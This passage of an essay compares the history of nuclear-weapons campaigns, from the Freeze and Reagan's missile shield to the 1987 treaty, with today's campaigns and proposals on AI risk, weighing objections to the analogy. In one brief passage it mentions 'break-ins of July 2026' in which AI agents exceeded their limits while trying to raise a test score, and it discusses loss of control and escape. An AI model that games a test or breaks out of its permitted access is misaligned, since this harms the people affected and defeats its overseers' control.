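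Reagan's accusation still damaged the campaigners' reputation, but it changed few minds about the freeze. In a December 1982 poll for Time, 39 per cent of registered voters agreed that foreign Communists had duped the movement's leaders, and 32 per cent saw the movement as a genuine grass-roots drive, down from 38 per cent in June. Support for the freeze was about the same in 1983 as in 1982.

Reagan was more successful when he offered people a different response to the nuclear threat. On 23 March 1983, six weeks before the House passed its nuclear freeze resolution, he proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on shooting down nuclear missiles in flight. He asked whether it wouldn't be better to save lives than to avenge them. The idea surprised even some senior Pentagon officials. The press soon called it Star Wars because it depended on lasers and computers that did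 not exist yet.

When Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, he agreed with the movement that people should not have to live under the threat of nuclear attack. He offered missile defence as a remedy that the United States could pursue without trusting Moscow. Graham (1986), in *Public Attitudes Towards Active Defense*, collected 46 national polls on missile defence from the early 1980s and found that up to 75 per cent of Americans supported the idea when pollsters described it as a defence. Most rejected it when the question emphasised the cost or nuclear weapons. About three-quarters also thought that the country already had a fairly effective defence against nuclear attack, although it had none.

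Critics said that the shield would not work, and that it might be dangerous if it did. A defence that could not stop a full Soviet attack might still stop the few missiles left after an American first strike, so Soviet generals could see it as preparation for one. In polls, many Americans expected the programme to speed up the arms race and did not necessarily feel safer, but they also thought it would push the Soviet Union to negotiate. Although the United States never built the shield Reagan described, Boyer thinks the proposal undercut the Freeze. This seems right, because it offered frightened voters a remedy that, unlike the Freeze, did not need Soviet consent.

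People who warn about AI should expect a similar offer. A government or a company can accept that advanced AI is dangerous and promise to build a better AI system to defend against it. Some of these defences may work, as some missile defences later did. But the promise lets developers keep building advanced AI, and voters will find it attractive for the same reasons that voters liked missile defence.

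### Who deserves credit for the 1987 treaty

In December 1987 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union gave up 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Historians and campaigners have variously credited the treaty to public protest, American strength and Gorbachev.

Wittner makes the strongest claims for protest, arguing that the movement forced Reagan to change his language and then his policy. In April 1982, a month after the freeze resolution reached Congress, Reagan told people who protested against nuclear war, "I'm with you". In the autumn of 1983 he told Secretary of State George Shultz that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should go to the Soviet leader and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Knopf's *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998)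 also argues that protest can push a government into arms talks.

The European protests probably mattered more to this treaty than the Freeze did. The Nation argues that they brought the missile talks forward to the autumn of 1981, much sooner than the administration's hard-liners had planned. That November Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would not deploy its new missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. The Wilson Center's summary of a talk by Wittner treats the proposal as a response to public opposition. The Freeze was still small, but hundreds of thousands of people had marched in Western Europe the month before. Some officials who liked the zero option expected Moscow to refuse it, and Moscow did refuse it for years, but both sides eventually accepted its terms.

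The argument for American strength is that the United States had something to trade because it began deploying missiles in West Germany and Britain in November 1983. If the protesters had stopped the deployment, the Soviet Union would have had less reason to give up twice as many missiles of its own. But the Soviet government first responded to the deployment by walking out of the talks, and the treaty took four more years.

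The missile shield may even have delayed an agreement. In Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing on extraordinary cuts in nuclear weapons, but Gorbachev insisted on limits to the shield and Reagan refused. In February 1987 Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had just released from internal exile, argued at a forum in Moscow that the shield would never work and should not hold up other agreements. Two weeks later Gorbachev agreed to negotiate separately on the European missiles.

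Gorbachev's rise to power best explains why the Soviet Union accepted the zero option when it did. Earlier Soviet leaders had faced the same missiles and much larger protests and had not accepted it. Wittner replies that the movement had helped to form Gorbachev's views, and cites a 1988 interview with an American newspaper in which Gorbachev said that his "new thinking" had absorbed the conclusions of physicians, scientists and antiwar organisations. The statement is weak evidence by itself, because a politician has reasons to flatter the peace movement in such an interview. But Gorbachev also met the movement's leaders often and, as they had urged, halted Soviet nuclear tests without waiting for the United States to do the same.

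The most plausible account combines all three explanations. Protesters helped to bring about the talks and the zero option, the American missiles meant that each side had something to give up, and Gorbachev accepted terms that his predecessors had turned down. Wittner goes too far when he says that by the early 1990s the Freeze had "succeeded in securing its objectives". By then the two countries had stopped testing and were cutting their arsenals, but the Soviet Union was also collapsing. At the other extreme, NuclearBan.US's *Economic Pressures and the INF Treaty*, written by campaigners, says that American nuclear policy did not change at all between 1981 and 1984, and gives some of the credit to later boycotts of weapons companies. That doesn't explain why the Soviet Union agreed.

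By the four measures of success, the Freeze won attention and majority support, and it contributed to a change of course. The danger shrank after 1987, but how much of that was due to the Freeze is very uncertain. Many activists thought at the time that they had failed. The Nation observes that they had lost the fight over deployment and didn't see how they had shaped the negotiations.

### Why people stopped marching

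The Freeze faded before the 1987 treaty. Press coverage fell sharply after 1983, and the campaign lost most of its activists after Reagan's re-election in November 1984. What was left of it merged in 1987 with SANE, which had campaigned against fallout. Activism had similarly collapsed after the test ban, while the number of weapons was still growing.

Boyer doubts that the earlier decline happened simply because the Pentagon and its contractors lulled the public. They had been powerful since the early 1950s, when people were frightened, and were still powerful when people lost interest, so their power alone cannot explain the change. He suggests several other causes.

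The test ban was a partial victory that made the danger seem smaller. The agreements that followed added to the impression of progress, and relations between the superpowers had eased.

The danger also became less visible as tests moved underground and missiles were kept in silos and submarines. The psychiatrist Jerome Frank observed in 1967 that people scarcely think about weapons they cannot see or smell. In 1970 two sociologists at the University of Missouri showed students a documentary about the victims of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and found them more opposed to nuclear war immediately afterwards. Boyer wonders whether the effect soon wore off, as it does for drivers who slow down after passing a bad accident and then speed up again.

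People found other kinds of reassurance too. Officials promised cheap electricity and medical wonders from the peaceful atom, and by 1973 the country had 37 nuclear power plants. Specialists in deterrence explained that the weapons existed so that nobody would use them. Their theories were hard for outsiders to follow, which discouraged people from challenging them.

Finally, other issues drew attention away from nuclear weapons. In a 1969 Gallup poll on the country's two or three most important problems, 63 per cent of Americans mentioned Vietnam and 2 per cent nuclear war. SANE's leaders quarrelled over how far to join the antiwar movement, and several resigned. The group had already lost its student branch in 1960, when it expelled Communists after a senator accused it of harbouring them. Radical students who tried to organise poor neighbourhoods found that residents cared more about rubbish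 collection than about the arms race.

Vietnam cannot have started the decline, though, because the United States did not send large forces there until 1965. The editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* noticed in January 1964 that the public mood had changed, and only 25 delegates came to the Student Peace Union's convention that spring, after which it disbanded. People seem to have left the movement because they felt reassured, and the war then kept them from returning.

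The order was different in the 1980s. Reagan's proposed missile shield, his re-election and the return to negotiations in 1985 weakened the Freeze while the danger was still high. The public's remaining fear faded later in the decade, as the danger shrank. The world's stock of nuclear warheads peaked at about 70,000 in 1986 and has since fallen by more than four-fifths. People had much better reason to lose interest after 1987 than after 1963, although thousands of warheads remained.

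### What AI campaigners ask for

In its March 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose it if the companies would not. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading company paused. The letter did get attention, and the extinction statement followed two months later.

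Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI that spring. The group wants an international treaty to stop the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers know how to build them safely and under democratic control. Its protests have usually been small. In June 2025 about 60 people gathered outside Google DeepMind's office in London. They said Google had broken a promise made at an international summit in Seoul by releasing a new model without promptly publishing a full safety report. Two months later 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter making the same complaint. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. The protesters had found a specific promise that outsiders could check, which helped them recruit people with far more influence.

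The Future of Life Institute also organised the October 2025 statement against superintelligence and published a poll on AI development. In the poll, 64 per cent of Americans thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or should never build it, while only 5 per cent favoured fast development with little regulation. A year later a new campaign, Team Human, began to demand an international agreement to slow AI down, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

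The most detailed proposals have come from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. In June 2026 his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared lawmakers facing AI to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory tests for dangers including biological weapons and loss of control. In September he called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. In November his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. The law might also make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause.

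Forsberg's three requirements, slightly adjusted, are a good test of these demands. A simple demand is easier to campaign for. A demand that outsiders can check is easier to enforce, and a government is more likely to accept one that also binds its rivals.

| Demand | Simple? | Checkable? | Mutual? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Freeze, 1980 | Yes | Missile tests, yes; factories, only with difficulty | Yes, it covered both superpowers |
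| Six-month pause, March 2023 | Yes | Partly, because nobody had agreed how to measure "more powerful than GPT-4" | In principle, but nothing bound Chinese laboratories |
| Ban on superintelligence, October 2025 | Yes | Not until somebody defines which training it covers | The wording is universal but includes no means of enforcement |
| Amodei's proposed law, November 2026 | No, it combines several measures | Largely, because evaluators would work inside the companies | Among American companies only |

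The 1963 test ban was simple, checkable and mutual, partly because it left underground testing alone. The simple AI demands are hard to check, the one checkable demand is hard to fit on a placard, and none of them yet binds China. A limit on the computing power that anyone may use to train a single AI system might come closest to having all three qualities. It can be stated in one sentence, and the data centres needed for the largest training runs are difficult to hide. But developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power, so negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit.

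The AI campaigns have also mobilised far fewer people than the Freeze did. Freeze volunteers collected 2.3 million signatures on paper, about one for every hundred Americans. The October 2025 statement has passed 100,000 signatures worldwide, although signing online takes less than a minute. Jacob Coxon's posts reached more people in a night than the Freeze could have in a year of public meetings, but none of those readers had to do anything. So far the AI movement has attention and, on some questions, majority support, but it lacks the churches, unions and city councils that the Freeze had recruited within four years.

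### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is his administration's name for AI in general). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it, though later announcements list SpaceX, which owns xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. These commitments are voluntary, but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make them legally binding.

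Officials met the six companies on 3 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They set deadlines for four central goals of the agreement, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, calls a "nonbinding accord".

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to have an internal safety team and an outside auditor.
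- In January 2027, the companies are to set minimum standards for their internal controls and begin reviews by their boards (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, gives both as January goals).

This is a modest change of course by the government. It is fairly simple, and anyone will be able to check whether a company has hired an auditor, though it will be much harder to tell whether the auditor can stop anything. The companies will choose and pay their own auditors, as banks once paid the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The accord does not ask anyone to slow down and does not cover Chinese companies.

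Amodei's law has drawn the opposite complaint, that it would be too strict and would serve the companies that asked for it. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called it "regulatory capture". The evaluators and risk assessments partly fit that description, although a law that applied only to the largest developers would spare small rivals the cost. The waiting period fits it badly because it would delay whichever company had just made the biggest advance, which would often be Anthropic. A better criticism is that foreign rivals would not have to wait.

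The voluntary accord could be called capture too, because the companies that agreed to it face no penalty for breaking it. Sacks's argument also can't explain why several companies have asked for a law when they already had an accord that would cost them much less.

### Whether the accord could calm people

The companies hope the accord will reassure the public. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said at the White House that the public needed confidence that the technology works as intended. The accord has some of what made the test ban reassuring, including a ceremony, famous signatures and a list of dates. In 1946, some people told pollsters that they let the government worry about the bomb. People who read that six companies have hired auditors could take the same view of AI.

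The accord will probably calm the public less than the test ban did. The most important reason is that the test ban removed most of the harm that had worried people, while hiring an auditor will not by itself reduce the number of cyberattacks or bring back a junior programmer's job. People also use AI every day, whereas few Americans ever saw a missile. New incidents would keep reminding them of the problem, and after each one reporters could ask what the auditors had been doing.

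That could change if companies kept their most capable systems for their own research and sold the public weaker, better-behaved ones. The riskiest work would move out of sight, much as nuclear tests moved underground in 1963, and people would see fewer failures while the danger grew. Campaigners could guard against this by demanding that the outside auditors examine systems the companies use only internally and publish what they find.

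The accord may have more effect on politicians. In October 1983, after the Senate had set the freeze aside, several senators proposed a "build-down", under which each country would retire two old warheads for every new one. It gave members who had just voted against the freeze a chance to support some form of arms control. A member of Congress who doesn't want to vote for Amodei's law can now use the accord in the same way, by saying that the companies should have time to show whether it works.

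## Objections to the comparison, and the replies

Most objections to comparing AI with nuclear weapons start from a difference between the two technologies. Hatz collected many of these objections in her 2025 review, along with the lessons that scholars have drawn in spite of them. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language writing that paired "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation", and then followed up the reference lists. She kept a work only if it was mainly about the risks or governance of AI, engaged seriously with a nuclear case or theory, and recommended something. The 43 works she kept deal with four problem areas:

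- the early years of a powerful technology, when scientists and officials first try to control it
- rivalry between states, including deterrence and arms races
- international institutions and agreements, with the International Atomic Energy Agency as a frequent model
- safety rules within one country, often based on those for nuclear power

Hatz found that many authors use the nuclear case in ways that do not require AI to resemble it closely. They borrow concepts such as deterrence to describe exactly how the rivalry over AI differs. They also look for policies that will not work, and differences between the two cases can help them do so. For example, an analyst can learn about inspecting AI by seeing why inspectors can account for uranium but not for copies of a program. Authors also cite bold proposals, such as the 1946 plans for international control, to persuade people to consider equally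 bold ones now.

This reply defends the comparison well for people who design policy, but it helps less with predicting how the public will respond. *The Day After* left policy views unchanged, and a campaigner has reason to expect the same of a film about AI only if the two audiences are alike in whatever caused that result.

### A technology people already use

Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon. Klyman and Piliero (2024) add in *AI and the A-bomb* that nuclear technology has a fairly clear line between civilian and military work. A power station can run without bomb-grade uranium, and the United States has energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries that aim to keep their nuclear work civilian. AI has no such line, because a system that helps chemists find new drugs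 could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

This difference badly weakens the nuclear precedent for treaties, because inspectors need something to look for. It also makes the public harder to persuade, because few people will turn against something that helps them with their work.

Governments once tried to give nuclear technology the same kind of appeal. President Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace" in December 1953, and the following year Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission predicted electricity "too cheap to meter". But civilian nuclear power was still mostly a promise, and Horowitz and Kahn note that it provides less than a tenth of the world's energy even now. People could also oppose bomb tests and still want power stations. ChatGPT had 100 million users within months of its release in 2022, so someone who hears a warning about AI may well have used it the same day.

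Many ordinary Americans did see a benefit in the bomb, because they believed it kept them safe. Nuclear campaigners therefore also had to address people who valued the thing they were warning about. The Freeze dealt with this by letting the United States keep the weapons it already had. AI campaigners can similarly ask developers to stop building stronger systems while people keep the present ones. That is a bigger sacrifice than the test ban was, because a stronger system might find a new medical treatment, while moving nuclear tests underground deprived no patient of one. If campaigners don't acknowledge this sacrifice, their opponents will point it out.

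### Companies in place of a state

Klyman and Piliero report that companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two. Several people at a Washington roundtable in February 2026 argued that talk of a Manhattan Project for AI obscures this difference. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports the discussion, which the Future of Life Institute helped to pay for. The participants noted that the American government does not build most of these systems, so it cannot manage them through central secrecy or direct control. Some companies also let anyone download their models. They cannot then recall a model, and users can cheaply remove its safeguards.

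A treaty on AI would therefore have to bind companies as well as governments. Klyman and Piliero find a precedent for this outside nuclear history, in the Outer Space Treaty, which makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space.

Campaigners can put pressure on companies in ways that would not have worked on the wartime army. Customers can leave, employees can speak publicly, and reporters can test the product. But companies also give the public a financial reason to want the work to continue. In *Against historic normalization*, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) thinks political economy is what separates AI from the Manhattan Project, and repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the project would not have crashed the stock market. Nobody knows how far markets would fall if AI development slowed, but Americans whose retirement funds are heavily invested in technology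 shares have a reason to worry.

AI companies also keep some evidence secret, as governments did with nuclear weapons. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, used internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster.

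The political scientist Rebecca Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She thinks three parts of the comparison need much more scrutiny: command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project framing. She concludes that the American government needs time and space to deal with the threats from advanced AI.

Gibbons begins her discussion of command and control with the president's sole authority to order a nuclear launch. The head of an AI company can similarly decide to release a model that could harm millions of people, although the harm would come later, when others used it maliciously. She finds the analogy helpful here because it shows the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. Some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree to a launch, members of Congress have proposed limits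 on the president's power to strike first, and polls show that most Americans are uncomfortable with sole authority.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates a chief executive's power. A president may have only minutes to decide and cannot recall a missile, while a company can test a model for weeks before releasing it. In June 2026 the American government also made Anthropic withdraw two models already on the market. On the other hand, voters choose the president but not a company's chief executive. "One person should not decide this alone" is a useful message for campaigners, because people can agree with it without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is.

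### A bomb waits for an order

A nuclear weapon does nothing until somebody uses it, whereas people who fear loss of control expect an AI system to act without being told to. In the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, Iskander Rehman writes that nuclear security is a matter of controlling people, through chains of command, locks and treaties. AI safety also means controlling a system that might outwit its makers. Even the automatic doomsday machine that people feared in the Cold War was a crude device with no aims of its own.

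Nuclear arsenals could still have caused a war that nobody had planned. On 3 June 1980, a computer chip that cost less than a dollar failed, and American warning screens showed Soviet missiles approaching. Officers checked other sensors and found nothing. In a paper for the Federation of American Scientists roundtable, nuclear policy specialist Ankit Panda attributes the Cuban missile crisis and similar moments to misperception, poor communication and bad incentives more than to the bomb itself. He concludes that technical work on alignment will not be enough if organisations rush systems into use and cut corners on testing. This lesson probably transfers well, because people under pressure to finish first take similar shortcuts with very different technologies.

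Deterrence transfers less well. It might restrain a rival government, but nobody knows how to deter a system that has escaped control.

The difference also changes what campaigners have to explain. After Hiroshima, nobody needed convincing that an atomic bomb could explode. Campaigners warning about loss of control have to persuade people that a program can do things its makers did not intend, and many will think of films about evil robots. The break-ins of July 2026 are a better example than any film of how a system could do harm without hating anyone, because OpenAI's agents were only trying to raise a test score.

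### Damage that spreads slowly

In early 2024, Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack objected to equating AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack. In *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation, they thought AI was more like nuclear winter, in which the damage spreads through global systems in complex and uncertain ways. Their examples of such damage from AI were disinformation that causes distrust, algorithms that increase polarisation, and synthetic media that weaken people's shared sense of reality.

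Panda and Rehman also think AI may spread gradually, as electricity did, without a moment like Hiroshima. Rehman adds that governments may not know when a rival has built superintelligence. In 1949 American aircraft used paper filters to catch radioactive dust from the first Soviet bomb, but software leaves no such dust. Panda writes that even with that evidence, President Truman seems to have kept doubting that the Soviet Union had the bomb.

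Nuclear winter is an odd model for slow harm, because it would start with a war and darken the sky within weeks. It is more like Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack's examples in that its harm is indirect, since many of its victims would live far from any explosion. The objection also applies to only some of the dangers from AI, such as the possible erosion of public trust over years. An engineered epidemic could spread around the world in weeks.

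If the harm is slow, a treaty that takes effect when somebody builds superintelligence will be hard to enforce, because governments may argue for years about whether anyone has. Slow harm is also hard to campaign against, because people get used to gradual change. Regular measurements can help, as they did with strontium in milk, especially if campaigners say in advance what level would alarm them.

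### All or nothing

Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack also warn that equating AI with nuclear attack encourages the "all-or-nothing thinking" behind some of the most dangerous parts of the arms race. Horowitz and Kahn make the more practical objection that time spent on an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would be better spent on other solutions, such as updating the bodies that already set standards for medicines, aviation and telecommunications.

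The Manhattan Project framing that Gibbons criticises, for example, suggests a secret government programme with one winner, although companies in several countries are building AI and publishing much of what they learn. Officials who think of AI this way may classify safety test results, which would deprive the public of evidence it needs to judge the warnings.

But nuclear history also contains many small agreements. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on how their warships should behave when they met at sea, without limiting the number of ships. Klyman and Piliero suggest that governments could adapt the agreement's advance notices to AI, with each side telling the other before it begins a large training run. People at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable favored small areas of agreement, voluntary commitments and regular talks rather than a single new institution.

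The objection therefore counts more against slogans than against the use of nuclear history. Someone who hears only that AI is as dangerous as nuclear war may conclude that the choice is to stop it or to win the race, and that a measure that cuts the risk by a tenth is hardly worth the effort. The roundtable's report recommends specifying the system, the use and the kind of human control under discussion, which is good advice for campaigners too.

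According to the notes to LaRoche and Panda's podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026), governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks. Voters can also demand domestic governance without waiting for a rival country to agree, which avoids a weakness of the 1946 campaign.

### If AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy, and they also question the premise behind the comparison. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. They explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They reject both the hopes and the fears that treat AI as a separate species, able to act on its own and perhaps superintelligent. They argue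 that businesses and governments take a long time to adopt even very capable technology, which gives people time to adjust. They favor making society better able to withstand AI's failures and misuse, and oppose trying to keep the technology in a few hands.

In July 2026 Narayanan told a machine-learning conference in Seoul that the framework was still correct "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In the talk, published as Narayanan (2026), *What will be left for us to work on?*, he said that people should take recursive self-improvement seriously, but that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everybody out of work.

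Results in mathematics in 2026 show how quickly AI systems have improved. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by the blogger djbinder, reports that people and AI systems resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in the six months to early December. The previous record for a whole year was four. This does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because their argument is about how technology changes society, and even a brilliant proof may not change how an insurance office works.

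The evidence from ordinary work supports them better. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the research group's own work. None met the standard the group expects of its employees on any task.

METR's assessment of Anthropic is harder to reconcile with their view. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. People still direct the work, so this is not yet recursive self-improvement, but it is a step towards the exception that Narayanan allows. His point about jobs is also compatible with a serious danger, because a system could escape its developers' control inside a laboratory before it had replaced any office workers.

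"Normal technology" is therefore still a fairly good description of AI's effects on the economy, but a weaker reason to dismiss the warnings than it was in 2025. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a treaty that held AI back would give up large benefits to prevent something that was never going to happen. The research on fear and attention would still be accurate, because it describes how people react to a warning whether or not the warning is sound. The normal-technology thesis also fits most users' experience of AI as a tool that drafts letters and sometimes makes mistakes. People who warn about AI need to explain what would make it stop being normal, and self-improvement is probably their clearest answer.

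### Gene splicing and climate change

Klyman and Piliero cite a list of 55 analogies for AI, but the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, thinks the atomic bomb may be the only precedent that helps explain why people keep building something they consider extremely dangerous. Scientists working on recombinant DNA, by contrast, stopped for a while.

In July 1974 a group of American biologists under Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is genetic material that scientists have joined from different organisms. They worried that the experiments might create dangerous microbes. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for the riskier experiments. The National Institutes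 of Health issued rules the following year. When the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, heard about a planned laboratory at Harvard, it imposed its own moratorium and asked a panel of residents to study the matter. The panel let the research go ahead with some extra safeguards.

The biologists were easy to believe because they had stopped their own experiments before asking anyone else to stop. People at the 2026 roundtable mentioned this restraint as a suggestive example for AI. The Cambridge panel also suggests that ordinary people can judge a technical danger if they have enough time and a specific question to answer.

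But the biologists had an easier task. Many of the laboratories depended on public grants, no company had yet made a fortune from the work, and researchers could test whether the altered bacteria were dangerous. Tests and experience were reassuring, and the authorities soon relaxed the rules. The biologists had also kept biological weapons and wider ethical questions off the Asilomar agenda, which made agreement easier. By contrast, no leading AI company adopted the pause proposed in the 2023 open letter.

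The economics of AI resemble those of climate change more closely than those of nuclear weapons. Almost everyone benefits from fossil fuels, private companies sell them, and a country that cuts back alone may lose business to its rivals. The damage also builds up over decades. But climate scientists have much better evidence for their warnings than people who warn about AI. They have measured carbon dioxide in the air at Mauna Loa in Hawaii since 1958, and the level has risen from about 315 parts per million to more than 420.

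| | Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Climate change | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would have to stop or change | A small number of laboratories | Nearly everyone | A few leading companies and their rivals abroad |
| What people would give up | Possible new medicines | Cheap energy, until substitutes are available | Possible discoveries and better tools |
| Evidence for the danger | Experiments on the altered organisms | Decades of measurements | Tests of present systems and judgement about future ones |

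The climate movement shows that people can keep a warning in public view for decades, which nuclear campaigners did not manage. New temperature records, storms and annual summits give reporters something to write about, and AI's products and failures may do the same. But how long an issue holds attention is a poor measure of its urgency. Nordhaus and Lynas (2025), in *One Nuclear War Can Ruin the Whole Climate*, call nuclear war the "far more imminent threat", but campaigners now give it much less attention.

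The climate case is also discouraging. The physicist James Hansen told the US Senate in 1988 that he was 99 per cent sure the world was really warming, and carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than half. Better evidence did not produce quick action while the alternatives were expensive. Wind and solar power are now cheap, so campaigners can ask people to replace fossil fuels instead of just giving them up. AI campaigners have less to offer as a replacement for superintelligence, but they could suggest specialised systems that predict the shapes of proteins or read medical scans.

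The nuclear case is still the best match for warning people about AI where a rival might race ahead and nobody has seen the catastrophe. Climate change is the better guide to warning people about something they buy and use.

### One history, without the war

All the lessons from nuclear warnings come from a history in which nobody used nuclear weapons in war after 1945. Hatz cites two reasons to be careful about relying on that history. Ord points out that it does not show what would have happened otherwise. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that it is only one case and that the record may be biased. For example, people who wrote memoirs about their campaigns had reasons to exaggerate their influence.

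Survival is weaker evidence about the danger than it seems. Suppose the chance of nuclear war was either 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent a year (both figures are invented). The world would get through 80 years without a war about 45 per cent of the time at the higher risk and 92 per cent at the lower. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should now favour the lower risk by about two to one. That is some evidence that the warnings were exaggerated, but it leaves about a one-in-three chance that the higher risk was real and the world was lucky to avoid war.

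It is even harder to tell whether the warnings prevented a war. People warned most loudly when relations between the superpowers were bad, so the overlap between loud warnings and real danger doesn't show whether the warnings reduced the danger. There was also no nuclear war in the quiet years after 1963, when few people were campaigning. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that revulsion against the bomb helped to keep American presidents from using it in Korea and Vietnam. If she is right, the warnings may have helped by strengthening that revulsion. But supporters of deterrence can explain, without reference to campaigners, why the superpowers never attacked each other.

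Tooze suspects that people like the nuclear comparison partly because the story ended well, with governments managing the arms race and the West winning the Cold War. He worries that the comparison leads them to underestimate how new the present situation is. An audience may hear "this is like the nuclear age" as a promise that things will work out. Panda adds that specialists still disagree about the main lessons of the nuclear age, including how deterrence works and whether anyone could control a nuclear war once it began.

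The single-case problem is less serious for narrower claims about communication. There were three surges of alarm, dozens of polls on nuclear testing and more than a dozen studies of *The Day After*, so researchers can compare one campaign with another. Most of that evidence is American and concerns one enemy, but researchers can use it without knowing why there was no war.

The same dispute will arise over AI if the coming decades pass without a catastrophe. Some people will say that the warnings worked, and others that there was never any danger. Both sides could make the dispute easier to settle by writing down now what they expect in the next few years, as the Franck committee did in 1945 when it predicted how soon other countries would catch up.
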